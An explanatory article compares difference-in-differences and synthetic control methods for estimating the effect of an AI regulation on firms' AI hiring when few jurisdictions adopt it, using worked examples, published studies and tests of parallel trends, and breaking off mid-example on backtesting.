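# Difference-in-Differences or Synthetic Control: Measuring the Effect of an AI Regulation on Firms When Few Jurisdictions Adopt It

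## How do difference-in-differences and synthetic control estimate the effect of a law?

Difference-in-differences (DiD) and synthetic control (SC) are statistical methods that estimate a law's effect by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. DiD has been a standard tool of applied economics for decades. In a well-known 1994 study, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania. SC is newer, and Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, trace it to a 2003 study of what terrorism cost the economy of the Basque Country. That study compared the Basque Country with a blend of two other Spanish regions. Both methods suit AI laws because states, countries and blocs tend to adopt such laws one at a time, which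 leaves many other places for comparison.

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose one state requires firms to audit the AI they use in hiring, and an analyst wants to know how this affected firms' interest in AI, measured by the number of AI jobs per 1,000 job postings. An experiment would be the cleanest way to find out, but governments don't assign laws at random. Henningsen, Low and colleagues (2025) make the same point about import tariffs in *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data*, and conclude that economists must do the best they can with observational data. But they also cite a 2010 comparison in which regression, matching and difference-in-differences overstated an effect by 20 to 82 per cent relative to an experiment on the same question.

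Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. In each year t a firm has two of them: Yₜ(1), its AI postings if the law applies to it, and Yₜ(0), its AI postings if the law does not. The effect of the law on that firm is the gap between the two. Nobody can measure this gap for any single firm, since a firm either faces the law or does not, so analysts settle for an average over the firms that do face it. This is the average effect on the treated, where "treated" is just the statistician's word for those who got the intervention:

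θₜ = E[Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) | firm is in the adopting state]

E is the average over the adopter's own firms, so even a perfect estimate of θₜ would not show what the same law would do in a different state.

The analyst can observe one half of the formula directly: how the adopter's firms behave once the law is in force. The other half is the counterfactual, the number of AI jobs these firms would have posted without the law. The analyst has to estimate it using the donor pool, the jurisdictions that did not adopt the law. The adopter's own past is useful only if there is no anticipation, meaning that before the law starts, its firms behave as they would if no law were coming.

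### Difference-in-differences

Take some invented figures.

| AI jobs per 1,000 postings | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting state | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Donor pool | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Gap | 2 | 1 | −1 |

DiD estimates the law's effect by subtracting the donors' change in AI postings from the adopter's. The adopter's postings rose by 3 and the donors' by 4, so the estimate is 3 minus 4, or −1. If the adopter's postings had also risen by 4, they would have reached 14 instead of 13. Comparing the adopter only with itself before the law would give an effect of 3, which leaves out the rise elsewhere. Comparing it with the donors only after the law would give an effect of 1, which leaves out the adopter's earlier lead of 2.

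The weak point is the phrase "like everyone else's". DiD gives the right answer only under parallel trends, the assumption that without the law the adopter's average outcome would have changed by as much as the donor pool's. The levels may differ for ever. Only the changes have to agree. With period 1 before the law and period 2 after it:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopter] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | donor pool]

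It is easy to see what happens when this fails. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives the conditions for exactly this two-period case, and a little algebra on them yields

DiD = θ₂ + { E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopter] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | donor pool] }

The estimate equals the true effect plus any difference in trends that would have existed without the law. If the adopter's postings would have risen by only 3 without the law, the true effect is zero and the −1 is error. If they would have risen by 5, the true effect is −2. The data in the table are consistent with both cases because we can't observe the adopter's Y₂(0). Henningsen and colleagues complain that economists often run a DiD without examining the parallel trends assumption, and they note that a violation can hide a real effect.

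### Synthetic control

The user of SC does not take the whole donor pool as the comparison. Instead the analyst looks for a mixture of donors that behaved like the adopter before the law, and takes that mixture as the forecast of what the adopter would have done afterwards. Each donor j gets a weight wⱼ. No weight may be negative, and together the weights must sum to one. Within those limits the analyst picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

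Σₜ ( Yₜ of the adopter − Σⱼ wⱼ Yⱼₜ )², over the years t before the law

Synthetic control chooses the donor weights that minimize the sum of squared yearly gaps between the adopter and the weighted average of donors before the law. The estimated effect in any later year is the adopter's actual figure minus the weighted average. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, which keeps the synthetic state within the range of the real ones. Because the weights don't depend on anything that happened after the law, an analyst can fix the comparison before seeing the result. Abadie and colleagues consider this a safeguard for honest research.

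Why should a mixture that matched in the past go on matching? Their justification is a model of the untreated outcome which, stripped of observed characteristics, looks like this:

Yⱼₜ(0) = δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is a shift that hits every state alike and εⱼₜ is noise. The model multiplies μⱼ, a lasting trait of state j such as how much of its economy is software, by λₜ, which is how much that trait counts in year t. If λₜ never changes, the trait adds the same amount every year, so subtracting "before" from "after" removes it and DiD works. But suppose a software-heavy economy matters far more for AI hiring after a wave of new chatbots than it did before. Then the subtraction leaves part of the trait's effect behind, and DiD counts it as an effect of the law. A synthetic state with the same μ as the adopter avoids this problem however λₜ changes. The analyst cannot see μ, but the argument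 is that a mixture of states can reproduce a long record of past outcomes only if its μ is about right. The record needs to be long because the bound on the error in their proof shrinks as the years before the law accumulate, and with few years and noisy data a mixture can match by luck.

The standard illustration of synthetic control is California's Proposition 99, a tobacco programme that voters passed in November 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Abadie and colleagues compared annual cigarette sales per person in California and other states from 1970 to 2000. They excluded states that had run large tobacco programmes or sharply raised their own taxes, which left a donor pool of 38. The average donor was a poor comparison because it sold 114.2 packs per person in 1988 against California's 90.1, and the two had been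 diverging since the late 1970s. They instead built a synthetic California by weighting the donors to match the state's past sales, prices, incomes, share of young people and beer consumption. Five states received all the weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). Synthetic California sold 91.6 packs per person in 1988. From 1989 to 2000, the real California sold almost 20 fewer packs per person a year on average than the synthetic one, and 26 fewer in 2000. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, Abadie and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 38 donors as if it had passed the programme. Relative to how well the method had fitted before 1989, no donor diverged as sharply as California, a result with a probability of 1 in 39 if the programme had been assigned to a state at random.

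The same exercise shows when SC fails. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in the pool in every year before the programme, so no average of other states could match it. Its mean squared gap before 1989 was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. SC would have the same problem with a state or country that leads the world in AI hiring.

### Removing the fixed gap first

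If the adopter's outcome is always higher than the donors' by roughly the same amount, the analyst can subtract each jurisdiction's own level before the law and match only the changes over time. This is synthetic control with differencing (SCD). The level subtracted may be the average over all the years before the law or the value in the last year before it. The analyst then chooses weights as in ordinary SC, and the estimate is the adopter's change from its own baseline minus the weighted average of the donors' changes from theirs.

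Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, put all of this into one line:

counterfactual for the adopter in year t = a + Σⱼ wⱼ Yⱼₜ

The constant a is a permanent gap between the adopter and its donors. DiD allows any gap but fixes the weights in advance. SC lets the weights vary but requires the gap to be zero, while SCD lets both vary. In their view, each restriction is an assumption about the world that analysts should defend for the case at hand, not impose out of habit. For instance, a zero gap is hard to justify if the adopter is an outlier.

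Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Difference In Differences*, compared the methods on the California data and got widely different estimates. DiD put the effect at 27.3 fewer packs per person per year, SC at 19.6, SCD at 11.1, and their own hybrid of DiD and SC at 15.6. They think DiD overstates the effect because, as the raw data show, California's sales were already falling faster than other states' before the programme, and DiD counts the continuation of that faster decline as an effect of the law. It is harder to choose between SC and SCD. Dropping the requirement of a zero gap cut the estimate by almost half, but with standard errors of 9.9 and 9.5 packs, we can't tell from the estimates alone which is closer to the truth.

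### Difference-in-differences has weights too

So far DiD looks like the method without weights. It has them, but the analyst does not usually see them. The average over all firms in the donor pool is the same thing as an average of the donors' own averages in which each donor counts in proportion to how many firms it has:

average over all donor firms = Σⱼ (firms in donor j ÷ firms in the donor pool) × (average in donor j)

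So a DiD on firm-level data is a weighted average of donors with wⱼ equal to donor j's share of the firms. Rincón and Song (2026), in *Causal Inference with Groupwise Matching*, prove that parallel trends amounts to the claim that these particular weights reproduce the adopter's change after the law. Liu (2025), in *Synthetic Parallel Trends*, independently reached the same reading of DiD's weights as population shares. With the same baseline, then, DiD and SCD are the same formula with different weights. In DiD they come from a head count and in SCD from the fit before the law. (If the analyst has only one figure per state, DiD usually gives every state the same weight, and Wyoming counts for as much as Texas.)

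Suppose the invented donor pool consists of two states, B with 300 firms and C with 100, and that we have one more year of data from before the law.

| AI jobs per 1,000 postings | Firms | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting state | | 8.5 | 10 | 13 |
| State B | 300 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| State C | 100 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Average donor firm | 400 | 5.5 | 8 | 12 |

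The bottom row contains the same 8 and 12 as before, and DiD again gives −1. State B has three quarters of the weight, and its postings rose by 5 after the law, which makes the adopter's rise of 3 look small by comparison.

SCD uses weights that match the adopter's change in postings before the law. Between the two early years, postings rose by 3 in B, 1 in C and 1.5 in the adopter, so a weight of one quarter on B and three quarters on C reproduces the adopter's rise exactly. With those weights, the donors' rise after the law is a quarter of 5 plus three quarters of 1, which is 2. The adopter's postings rose by 3, so SCD estimates an effect of +1, meaning that the law increased AI hiring. Equal weights would give a donor rise of 3 and an estimated effect of zero. The same table can therefore yield a negative, positive or zero effect, depending only on the weights given to B and C.

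Ordinary SC also gives +1 here, because the same weights happen to reproduce the adopter's levels as well as its changes. If every one of the adopter's figures were 5 higher, the weights would no longer match its levels. The DiD and SCD estimates would stay the same, because a constant drops out of any change. But no mixture of B and C would be high enough to match the adopter, so SC would put all the weight on C, the closest match, and estimate an effect of +6, even though the adopter was already 4 above C in the year before the law.

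Weighting donors by head count needs no past data and cannot overfit, but a donor with many firms, such as B with its 300, is not necessarily similar to the adopter. Weights based on past fit favour donors that behaved like the adopter, but they rely on that similarity continuing. Rincón and Song also distinguish two versions of parallel trends. Under the weaker version, the adopter would have moved with the donor pool's average. Under the stronger version, it would have moved with every donor, so any weights would work. The stronger version is false in the example because B's rise of 5 and C's rise of 1 cannot both match the adopter's untreated rise, so the validity of the estimate depends on the choice of weights.

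### Why few adopters make the choice matter

Economists mostly apply DiD where many units adopt a policy and SC where one or a few do, as Arkhangelsky and colleagues observe. They do so because drift unrelated to the policy partly averages out across many adopters. If thirty states adopted an AI law, some would drift upwards from the donors and others downwards for their own reasons, and much of this would cancel unless states adopted the law because of where they were heading. With one adopter, all of its drift goes into the estimate, and the choice of donors is the main way to remove it. No weights can remove a shock that hits only the adopter in the same year as the law.

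Data on more firms do not help much either. Ten thousand firms in one state share its labour market, politics and economic cycle, so for this purpose they behave like one observation. The usual standard errors hide this problem because they shrink as firms are added. Abadie and colleagues point out that if the analyst had data on every firm in every state, standard errors that measure only sampling would fall to zero, but the doubt about whether the control group tracks the counterfactual would be as large as before. Even then, the average donor firm may be a bad match for the adopter, or weights that fitted before the law may stop fitting after it. Rincón and Song prove that whether DiD or SCD is better depends on which of these errors is larger.

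## When does difference-in-differences beat synthetic control with differencing?

Rincón and Song define both errors exactly and, in the March 2026 version of their paper, use the definitions to rank DiD against SCD. In an invented example, state A has 80 per cent of the donor firms and state B has the other 20 per cent. The outcome is AI jobs per 1,000 postings, and the law starts in year 4. Each entry in the table is a change from year 3, the last year before the law.

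| Change from year 3 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| State B | −8 | −5 | 0 | +6 |
| Adopter | −6 | −3.5 | 0 | +1 |
| DiD comparison (80/20) | −4.8 | −2.6 | 0 | +2.8 |
| SCD comparison (50/50) | −6 | −3.5 | 0 | +4 |

An even split of A and B reproduces the adopter's record exactly, so SCD uses that mixture. In year 4 the mixture rises by 4 and the adopter's postings rise by 1, so the SCD estimate is −3. DiD weights the donors by head count, which gives a rise of 2.8 and an estimate of −1.8. DiD may be closer to the truth, even though SCD fits years 1 to 3 perfectly and DiD misses by 1.2 and 0.9.

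### Matching error

For any set of weights w, the matching error in year t is

eₜ(w) = (adopter's change without the law) − Σⱼ wⱼ (donor j's change)

Before the law, the adopter's change without the law is its observed change, so the analyst can compute the error. With head-count weights, the error is −1.2 in year 1, −0.9 in year 2 and 0 in year 3. Rincón and Song average the squared errors separately over the years before and after the law. In the example, the average before the law is 0.75 for DiD and 0 for SCD.

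The average after the law depends on how much the adopter would have changed in year 4 without the law, which nobody knows. If that change is x, DiD's matching error in year 4 is x − 2.8 and SCD's is x − 4. Leaving aside chance variation among firms, each estimate equals the true effect plus its matching error, so the method whose matching error after the law is closer to zero is more accurate.

Suppose x is 3.2. The true effect is then 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. DiD's estimate of −1.8 is off by 0.4 and SCD's estimate of −3 is off by 0.8, so the squared error is 0.16 for DiD and 0.64 for SCD. Although DiD fitted worse before the law, its estimate is closer for any x below 3.4, the midpoint between the two comparison figures.

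An ordinary event could make x equal 3.2. Suppose the adopter does behave like an even mixture of A and B, but in year 4 a large AI company opens a laboratory in B, which adds 1.6 to B's figure. Without the laboratory, B would have risen by 4.4. The adopter has no such laboratory, so it would have risen by half of 2 plus half of 4.4, which is 3.2. SCD puts half the weight on B, so the laboratory raises its comparison by 0.8. DiD puts only a fifth of the weight on B, so the laboratory raises its comparison by 0.32. Without the laboratory, DiD's comparison would have been 0.72 too small because its weight on B is too low, so the increase happens to offset part of that error.

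Since the true effect is 1 − x, x is below 3.4 exactly when the law's effect is above −2.4. The analyst would therefore need to know roughly how large the effect was to pick the better method for estimating it. The figures for years 1 to 3 are the same whatever x is, so tests on them can make some values of x more plausible than others but cannot determine x.

### Extrapolation error

Part of a matching error may be unavoidable. If x were 8, no mixture of A and B could reach it, since B rose by only 6. The best available weights would put everything on B and still miss by 2. Rincón and Song therefore subtract the smallest mean squared matching error that any allowed weights could achieve, and call the remainder the matching error in regret, or MER:

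MER(w) = mean squared matching error of w − smallest mean squared matching error of any weights

They compute one MER for the years before the law and one for the years after. The extrapolation error is the increase from one to the other:

extrapolation error of w = MER after the law − MER before the law

(Most writing on synthetic control uses "extrapolation" for comparisons that go outside the range of the donors. Here it means carrying weights forward in time.)

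When x is 3.2, a 70/30 mixture of A and B would have matched the adopter exactly in year 4, so the unavoidable part is zero. DiD's MER after the law is 0.16 and SCD's is 0.64. SCD's MER before the law is zero in every application, because the analyst chooses the SCD weights to minimise that error. SCD's extrapolation error therefore equals its MER after the law.

This simplifies the comparison. SCD's extrapolation error and DiD's matching error after the law both measure how far a set of weights misses the counterfactual, beyond what any weights would miss. The fit before the law isn't part of this comparison and matters only as a reason to expect SCD's weights to stay accurate after it.

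DiD weights donor states by their number of firms. This is easiest to defend when state borders hardly matter for the outcome, because then every donor firm is about equally good evidence. If AI hiring depends mostly on each state's industries and universities, there is no particular reason to expect the largest donor state to be the best comparison.

### Regret and the theorem

In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice would have done. Here the loss is the squared gap between the estimated and the true effect, averaged over the years after the law. A possible world is a full account of how firms' outcomes behave, including the untreated outcomes that nobody sees. A method's regret in a given world is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best rule for choosing weights in that world. Its maximal regret is the largest regret over all the worlds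 under consideration. Subtracting the best achievable loss keeps a world where every weighting does badly from determining which method ranks higher.

With K donors and n firms, the theorem of Rincón and Song has two halves:

- DiD has the smaller maximal regret if SCD's extrapolation error > DiD's MER after the law + Cεₙ
- SCD has the smaller maximal regret if SCD's extrapolation error < DiD's MER after the law − Cεₙ

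C is a fixed constant, and εₙ, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, allows for the error in estimating averages and weights from a finite number of firms. If the two errors differ by less than Cεₙ, the theorem gives no ranking.

The theorem compares the two estimators' worst-case errors over the same set of worlds, and the choice of that set can decide which error is smaller. If the analyst in the example thinks x could be anything from 3 to 5, DiD does worst at 5, where its regret is (5 − 2.8)², or 4.84. SCD does worst at either end, where its regret is 1. SCD therefore has the smaller maximal regret, even though DiD would be more accurate if x were 3.2. If the analyst instead thinks x lies between 2 and 3.5, the maximal regrets are 0.64 for DiD and 4 for SCD, and the ranking reverses. The range can't be read from the data, so the analyst has to argue for it from what is known about the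 adopter and its donors.

The allowance is also larger than the phrase "shrinks with the number of firms" might suggest. Its formula is

εₙ = ((K + 1) m⁴ ÷ c) × {1/(π√n) + 1/(π²n) + exp(−πn/8)}

where π is the smallest share of firms in any one jurisdiction, m is a bound on the size of the outcomes, and c measures how distinct the donors' histories are. Give m and c their most favourable value, which is 1. With nine donors, an adopter of the same size as each of them and 10,000 firms in all, εₙ comes to 1.1. On that scale no squared matching error can exceed 16, so the theorem can still separate the methods when the gap between them is large. Now take 49 donors, a million firms, and a smallest state with 0.2 per cent of them. εₙ rises to 37.5, which is more than any possible gap, and unless C is well below 1 the theorem ranks nothing. This is a weakness of a worst-case proof and says little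 about how accurate the methods are in practice. But it means that an analyst with fifty very unequal states can't cite the theorem as a guarantee for either method.

### What the proof assumes

Rincón and Song assume no anticipation and that firms are independent of one another. Independence is a milder assumption than it sounds for firms in the same state, because the proof treats events that hit a whole state, such as the laboratory in state B, as fixed facts about that state's average. The theorem still holds when such events occur, but they directly enter the matching error. Adding more firms reduces only εₙ, not the matching error.

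The bound on the outcomes may be a problem for AI data. The proof requires the average fourth power of the outcome to stay below a limit, and that limit enters εₙ directly. If a few companies post most of the AI jobs, the fourth power of their figures can be very large. Using shares of postings instead of counts, as in the example, largely removes this problem.

The most demanding assumption is that there are enough periods before the law. With too few, many sets of weights fit those periods equally well but predict different outcomes afterward. Suppose that the example has data for only years 2 and 3 before the law, and that a third donor, state C, has −3.5 in year 2 and +3 in year 4. Splitting the weight evenly between A and B fits the adopter perfectly, and so does putting all the weight on C. The estimated effect is −3 with the even split and −2 with C alone, and mixtures of the two give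 every value in between.

To rule this out, Rincón and Song require that no donor's history of changes be a combination of the other donors' histories. They note that this takes at least as many pre-law periods as donors, but differencing uses up one more. Subtracting the last pre-law year makes every donor's entry for that year zero. Subtracting the average of the pre-law years also uses up one period, because the resulting entries must sum to zero. With K donors, the condition as stated therefore needs at least K + 1 periods. The original example, with two donors and three years, just meets it.

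The proof probably needs only K periods, not the stricter count. It applies the condition only to differences between two sets of weights. Each set sums to one, so their difference always sums to zero, which makes up for the lost period. For instance, with two donors and two pre-law years, the condition fails as written, but only one mixture of A and B fits year 2.

Either way, the requirement is hard to meet. An analyst who compares one American state with the other 49 needs about fifty periods, which means half a century of annual data or a little over four years of monthly data. Many well-known studies have too few periods. The California tobacco study had 38 donors and 19 earlier years. Doudchenko and Imbens list a re-analysis of the 1980 Mariel boatlift, the sudden arrival of Cuban workers in Miami, with 44 possible comparison cities and seven earlier years. The study of German reunification,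 with 16 countries and 30 years, meets the requirement. For panels with many more donors than periods, Doudchenko and Imbens suggest that it may be better to look for donors that individually resemble the adopter, since the data contain little information about how to combine them.

Using shorter time periods helps to meet the count. Rincón and Song did this when they re-examined a 2007 Arizona law that penalised firms for knowingly hiring unauthorised workers. An earlier study had used annual data, but they used monthly data, which gave them 114 months before the law for 46 donor states. They estimated that the law cut the share of non-citizen Hispanic residents by 2 percentage points. Starting the data in 2003 instead of 1998 left 54 months, still enough to satisfy the condition. The estimate hardly changed, at 1.9 points, but only two of the nine states that had received weight, New Jersey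 and Kansas, kept any. Months in which all states drift together add to the count but provide little information for distinguishing donors, which makes c small and εₙ large in the theorem.

### When the two methods agree

If trends are parallel before the law as well as after it, the two methods use the same weights. Parallel trends before the law mean that the head-count mixture of donors reproduces the adopter's earlier changes exactly, with zero matching error. SCD uses the weights that minimize this error, and given enough periods, only the head-count weights bring it to zero.

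Rincón and Song state this result for trends that are parallel both before and after the law, but the argument for identical weights uses only the years before it. The shared estimate is correct if trends are also parallel after the law. If trends were exactly parallel before the law but not after, SCD would miss by as much as DiD. An analyst who finds parallel trends in the early years and switches to SCD as insurance therefore gains nothing. When the two methods differ by more than chance would explain, the adopter was not moving in parallel with the donor pool before the law, but it may have done so afterwards. In the example, it does so if x is 2.8, and DiD is then exactly right.

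The methods can give different estimates from a sample even when their weights are identical in principle. Rincón and Song simulated three scenarios, each with a true effect of 0.1, and measured how far each method's estimate was from that effect on average. The figures below are for 10 donors, 49 periods before the law and 1,500 individuals.

| Simulated world | Average error of SCD | Average error of DiD |
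|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends before and after the law | 0.079 | 0.145 |
| No parallel trends, but the best weights stay the same | 0.092 | 1.914 |
| Parallel trends after the law, but the adopter resembled a different mixture before | 1.163 | 0.145 |

In the top row, SCD was about twice as accurate although both methods were targeting the same weights, probably because the sampled individuals differ slightly from the population, and weights fitted to the sample can adjust for this while head counts can't. In each of the other two rows, one method fails badly in a setting designed to make it fail, with errors more than ten times the true effect. These results confirm the theorem but don't show how often each setting occurs in practice, and the authors warn against reading much into which failure is larger.

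### Why earlier work favoured SCD

Two earlier papers came out in favour of SCD, and neither contradicts the theorem. Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, start from the factor model that also underlies ordinary synthetic control, with its lasting traits μⱼ and their changing importance λₜ. They let the number of periods before the law grow without limit while the number of donors stays fixed. With a single trait, the analyst who fits SCD to such a long record ends up minimising

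Q(w) = σ²(1 + Σⱼ wⱼ²) + Ω(μ of the adopter − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ)²

where σ² is the variance of the states' own noise and Ω is the variance of λₜ. Then comes the crucial assumption, that noise and common shocks behave the same way after the law as before it. Under that assumption Q(w) is also the expected squared error of the estimate after the law. DiD's weights are just one candidate among all those that SCD could have chosen, and SCD chose the minimum. It cannot do worse.

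Ferman and Pinto assume that the function SCD minimises over the past is also the function that measures error in the future. In the terms of the 2026 theorem, they assume that the extrapolation error is zero. They acknowledge that without this stability they cannot rank the methods in general, and they construct a case in which DiD has the smaller error. This can happen when an adopter's decision depends on a shock that varied little in the past, so that past data contain almost no information about who is exposed to it, and the plain average of the donors happens to match the adopter's exposure.

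Their simulations still give SCD a good deal of support. They modelled monthly employment in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1982 to 2019, then generated artificial histories in which the law had no effect. With stable shocks, SCD's standard errors were roughly 40 to 50 per cent smaller than DiD's. They then made one common shock jump after the law, with the treated state unusually exposed to that shock. Both methods were biased, but SCD's bias was about half of DiD's with 120 months of earlier data and about a third with 480 months.

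The remaining bias does not disappear however long the record is. The term σ²Σⱼwⱼ² in the formula for Q is smallest when the weights are equal, so the best-fitting weights average out noise by being more even than weights that would match the adopter's traits. The older result that error shrinks as the record lengthens applies when the synthetic state tracks the adopter closely throughout, which is rare if the states' own noise is large. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (October 2026) still describes differencing as only a partial remedy for this bias.

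Chen (2022), in *Synthetic Control as Online Linear Regression*, lets an adversary choose every outcome, within fixed bounds, instead of modeling outcomes. No method can guarantee a small error in this setting, but Chen proves that SCD will do almost as well as the weighted version of DiD that turns out best in hindsight. Ordinary DiD is one of these weighted versions, so SCD can't do much worse than it either. DiD has no such guarantee relative to SCD, because the adversary can always choose outcomes for which fixed weights do badly and some other weights do well.

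However, the guarantee concerns an average over dates. Chen supposes that the law might have started in any period of the record, applies the method as if it had started in each, and averages the squared errors for the first period after each start. For a real law with one date, the result describes the expected error only if the date was random and no period was much more likely than another. For ordinary SC, Chen allows some dates to be more likely than others, but the bound on the error then grows in proportion to how uneven the probabilities are. If a record covers 60 months and the law was certain to start in one of three particular months, each equally likely, the bound becomes 20 times as large.

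The averages must also cover a long period to be useful. Chen scales all outcomes to lie between −1 and 1, so no squared error can exceed 4. For 20 donors, his bound on how far ordinary SC falls behind the best weights stays above 4, and so is uninformative, until the record reaches roughly 730 periods, or sixty years of monthly data. He notes that the constant for the differenced version is worse. SCD may do far better than such bounds suggest, but Rincón and Song are right that the result offers little to an analyst with a short record and a known date.

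### Which of these settings looks like an AI law?

AI laws have the short record and known date that Rincón and Song assume. An AI hiring law that took effect in January 2026 would have a record of 37 full months between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the law's start, while the shortest record in Ferman and Pinto's simulations is 120 months. The date is also hardly random, since legislators tend to act on AI after an event that may also have changed what firms were doing.

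Stability is the more important question. A wave of new chatbots might favour software-heavy economies everywhere. SCD's weights would remain good if its weighted mix of donors is as software-heavy as the adopter, but DiD's equal weights may not. The adopter itself might also change, for instance because a cluster of AI companies settles there a year before the law. SCD would then keep using weights that fit the state as it was, and DiD would do better if the donor pool's simple average happens to suit the state as it is now. Both kinds of change are easy to imagine in AI, but only the second gives DiD a systematic reason to do better, and only under that condition.

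So the general results in SCD's favour do not transfer to AI laws, and the theorem that does fit the setting favours neither method. That theorem also fits less well than it first appears, because the 37 months fall short of the fifty or so needed for a comparison with all the other American states. The analyst can cut the donor pool to thirty-odd states, but the choice of states is then another judgement that could change the estimate. The analyst can instead start the record earlier. Ferman and Pinto warn that a longer record can increase the bias if the states' traits were different in the early years, because the analyst then fits the weights to a relationship that has since changed. For AI hiring, going back to January 2016 would give 120 months, more than twice the required number, but all 83 of the added months predate the release of ChatGPT.

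## How can an analyst tell which error is larger?

Both errors in the theorem occur after the law, when nobody can observe what the adopter's outcome would have been without it. The analyst has to guess their size from the adopter's outcomes before the law and the donors' outcomes before and after it. The most common check uses only the adopter's earlier outcomes and applies only to DiD.

### Tests for parallel trends before the law

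For each quarter before the law, the analyst takes the gap between the adopter and the average donor firm and subtracts the gap in the last quarter before the law. The results are DiD's matching errors, such as the −1.2 and −0.9 in the earlier example with states A and B. If none of them differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the study is said to pass. *Nothing to See Here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield 2018, last revised January 2026) reviews all 51 DiD studies that two leading medical journals published between 2018 and 2022. In 27, the researchers had plotted both groups' outcomes and judged that the lines looked parallel. In 18, they had tested whether the slopes differed and accepted parallel trends when the p-value was above 0.05.

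A noisy study passes such a test easily. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth 2022) explains why with a simple example. The law has no effect, but the adopter drifts upwards from the donors by the same amount each quarter, and the analyst has data for the baseline quarter and one quarter on either side. The drift therefore opens a gap of the same size before and after the baseline. If the test detects this gap half the time, an analyst who goes ahead whatever the test shows will also find a "significant" effect of the law half the time, rather than the usual 5 per cent.

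Samples that pass the pre-trend test are more biased on average than samples overall. The analyst measures the earlier and later gaps from the same baseline quarter, so a baseline that happens to be too low hides the earlier drift and exaggerates the later rise. If the drift is 1.96 standard errors per quarter, which the test detects half the time, and every quarter is equally noisy, Roth's formula gives an average bias of 1.96 standard errors over all samples and about 2.36 over those that pass.

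Roth also took the number of periods and the noise from 12 published economics papers and calculated how a drift with a 50 per cent chance of detection would affect each paper's estimate. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the effect the paper had reported, and a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time. Among results that passed the test, the bias in the average effect was as much as 48 per cent larger. These figures assume a straight-line drift, and papers with weak tests may have been more likely to be published.

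A larger sample gives the test more power. In the simulations of *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63 per cent of the time with 1,000 units. But adding firms is a poor substitute for adding jurisdictions. With one adopter and 100,000 firms, a test whose standard errors treat the firms as independent will flag trivial differences, while one whose standard errors allow for state-wide shocks may have hardly any power.

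Even if two groups' past trends match perfectly, later events can affect them differently. Basu and Small (2020), in *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis*, studied whether mountaintop-removal coal mining raised death rates in 32 Appalachian counties, using 1979 to 1989 as the baseline. More than 80 per cent of the mining counties were deeply rural, against about 46 per cent of the others, and the opioid crisis that began in the late 1990s hit rural areas especially hard. An analyst could not have detected the crisis's uneven effect in death rates from the 1980s. Basu and Small instead paired each mining county with one of similar income, education and remoteness, traits that plausibly affected how hard later events would hit. Their interval then included substantial harm, no effect and a small benefit. For an AI law, the equivalent would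 be to compare states with similar shares of software firms, whatever their past hiring looked like.

The test is also a poor guide to choosing between DiD and SCD. If earlier trends were exactly parallel, the two methods coincide, so there is no choice to make. Otherwise, the test can't show how well either method's weights will suit the years after the law.

Bilinski and Hatfield propose to reverse the burden of proof. In their "non-inferiority" test the starting assumption is that non-parallel trends distort the estimate by at least some amount δ, and the analyst has to find evidence against it. They compute the DiD estimate twice, once as usual and once letting the adopter have its own straight-line trend. The difference between the two is

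DiD − trend-adjusted DiD = (T ÷ 2) × θ

where T is the number of periods in the study and θ is the drift per period. In a study of 12 quarters, a drift of 0.1 a quarter moves the estimate by 0.6. The study passes only if the data rule out a difference as large as δ, so a noisy study now fails.

Bilinski and Hatfield tried this on a study of the American health reform of 2010, which let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until 26. The original researchers had found no statistically significant difference in trends before the reform, and estimated that it raised coverage through parents by 7 percentage points. Bilinski and Hatfield took thresholds of 2.1 and 5.3 points from effects reported in another study. Four of the five kinds of coverage passed at 5.3 points, but coverage through parents, which had the largest estimated effect, did not. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends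 in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applies the same reversal to a 2004 data set and concludes that the effects found there may just be differences in trends too subtle for the usual tests to detect.

The test has little power when δ is small. Bilinski and Hatfield simulated 60 units, half of them treated, with perfectly parallel trends. The data passed 88 per cent of the time when δ equalled the effect that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, but only 12 per cent of the time when δ was a fifth of that. Pass rates will probably be lower with one adopter instead of thirty.

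### Backtests on the adopter's own past

SCD needs a different check, because its weights are chosen to fit the past. The analyst can pretend that the law came earlier, choose the weights using only the quarters before that date, and predict the later ones. In the invented panel below, all six quarters come before the real law. The analyst chooses the weights on quarters 1 to 4 and tests the predictions on quarters 5 and 6.

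| Change in AI jobs per 1,000 postings since quarter 4 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State D (75% of donor firms) | −4 | −3 | −2 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| State E (25% of donor firms) | −8 | −5 | −4 | 0 | +5 | +7 |
| Adopter | −6 | −4 | −3 | 0 | +2.5 | +5 |
| SCD comparison (50/50) | −6 | −4 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +5 |
| DiD comparison (75/25) | −5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 0 | +2 | +4 |

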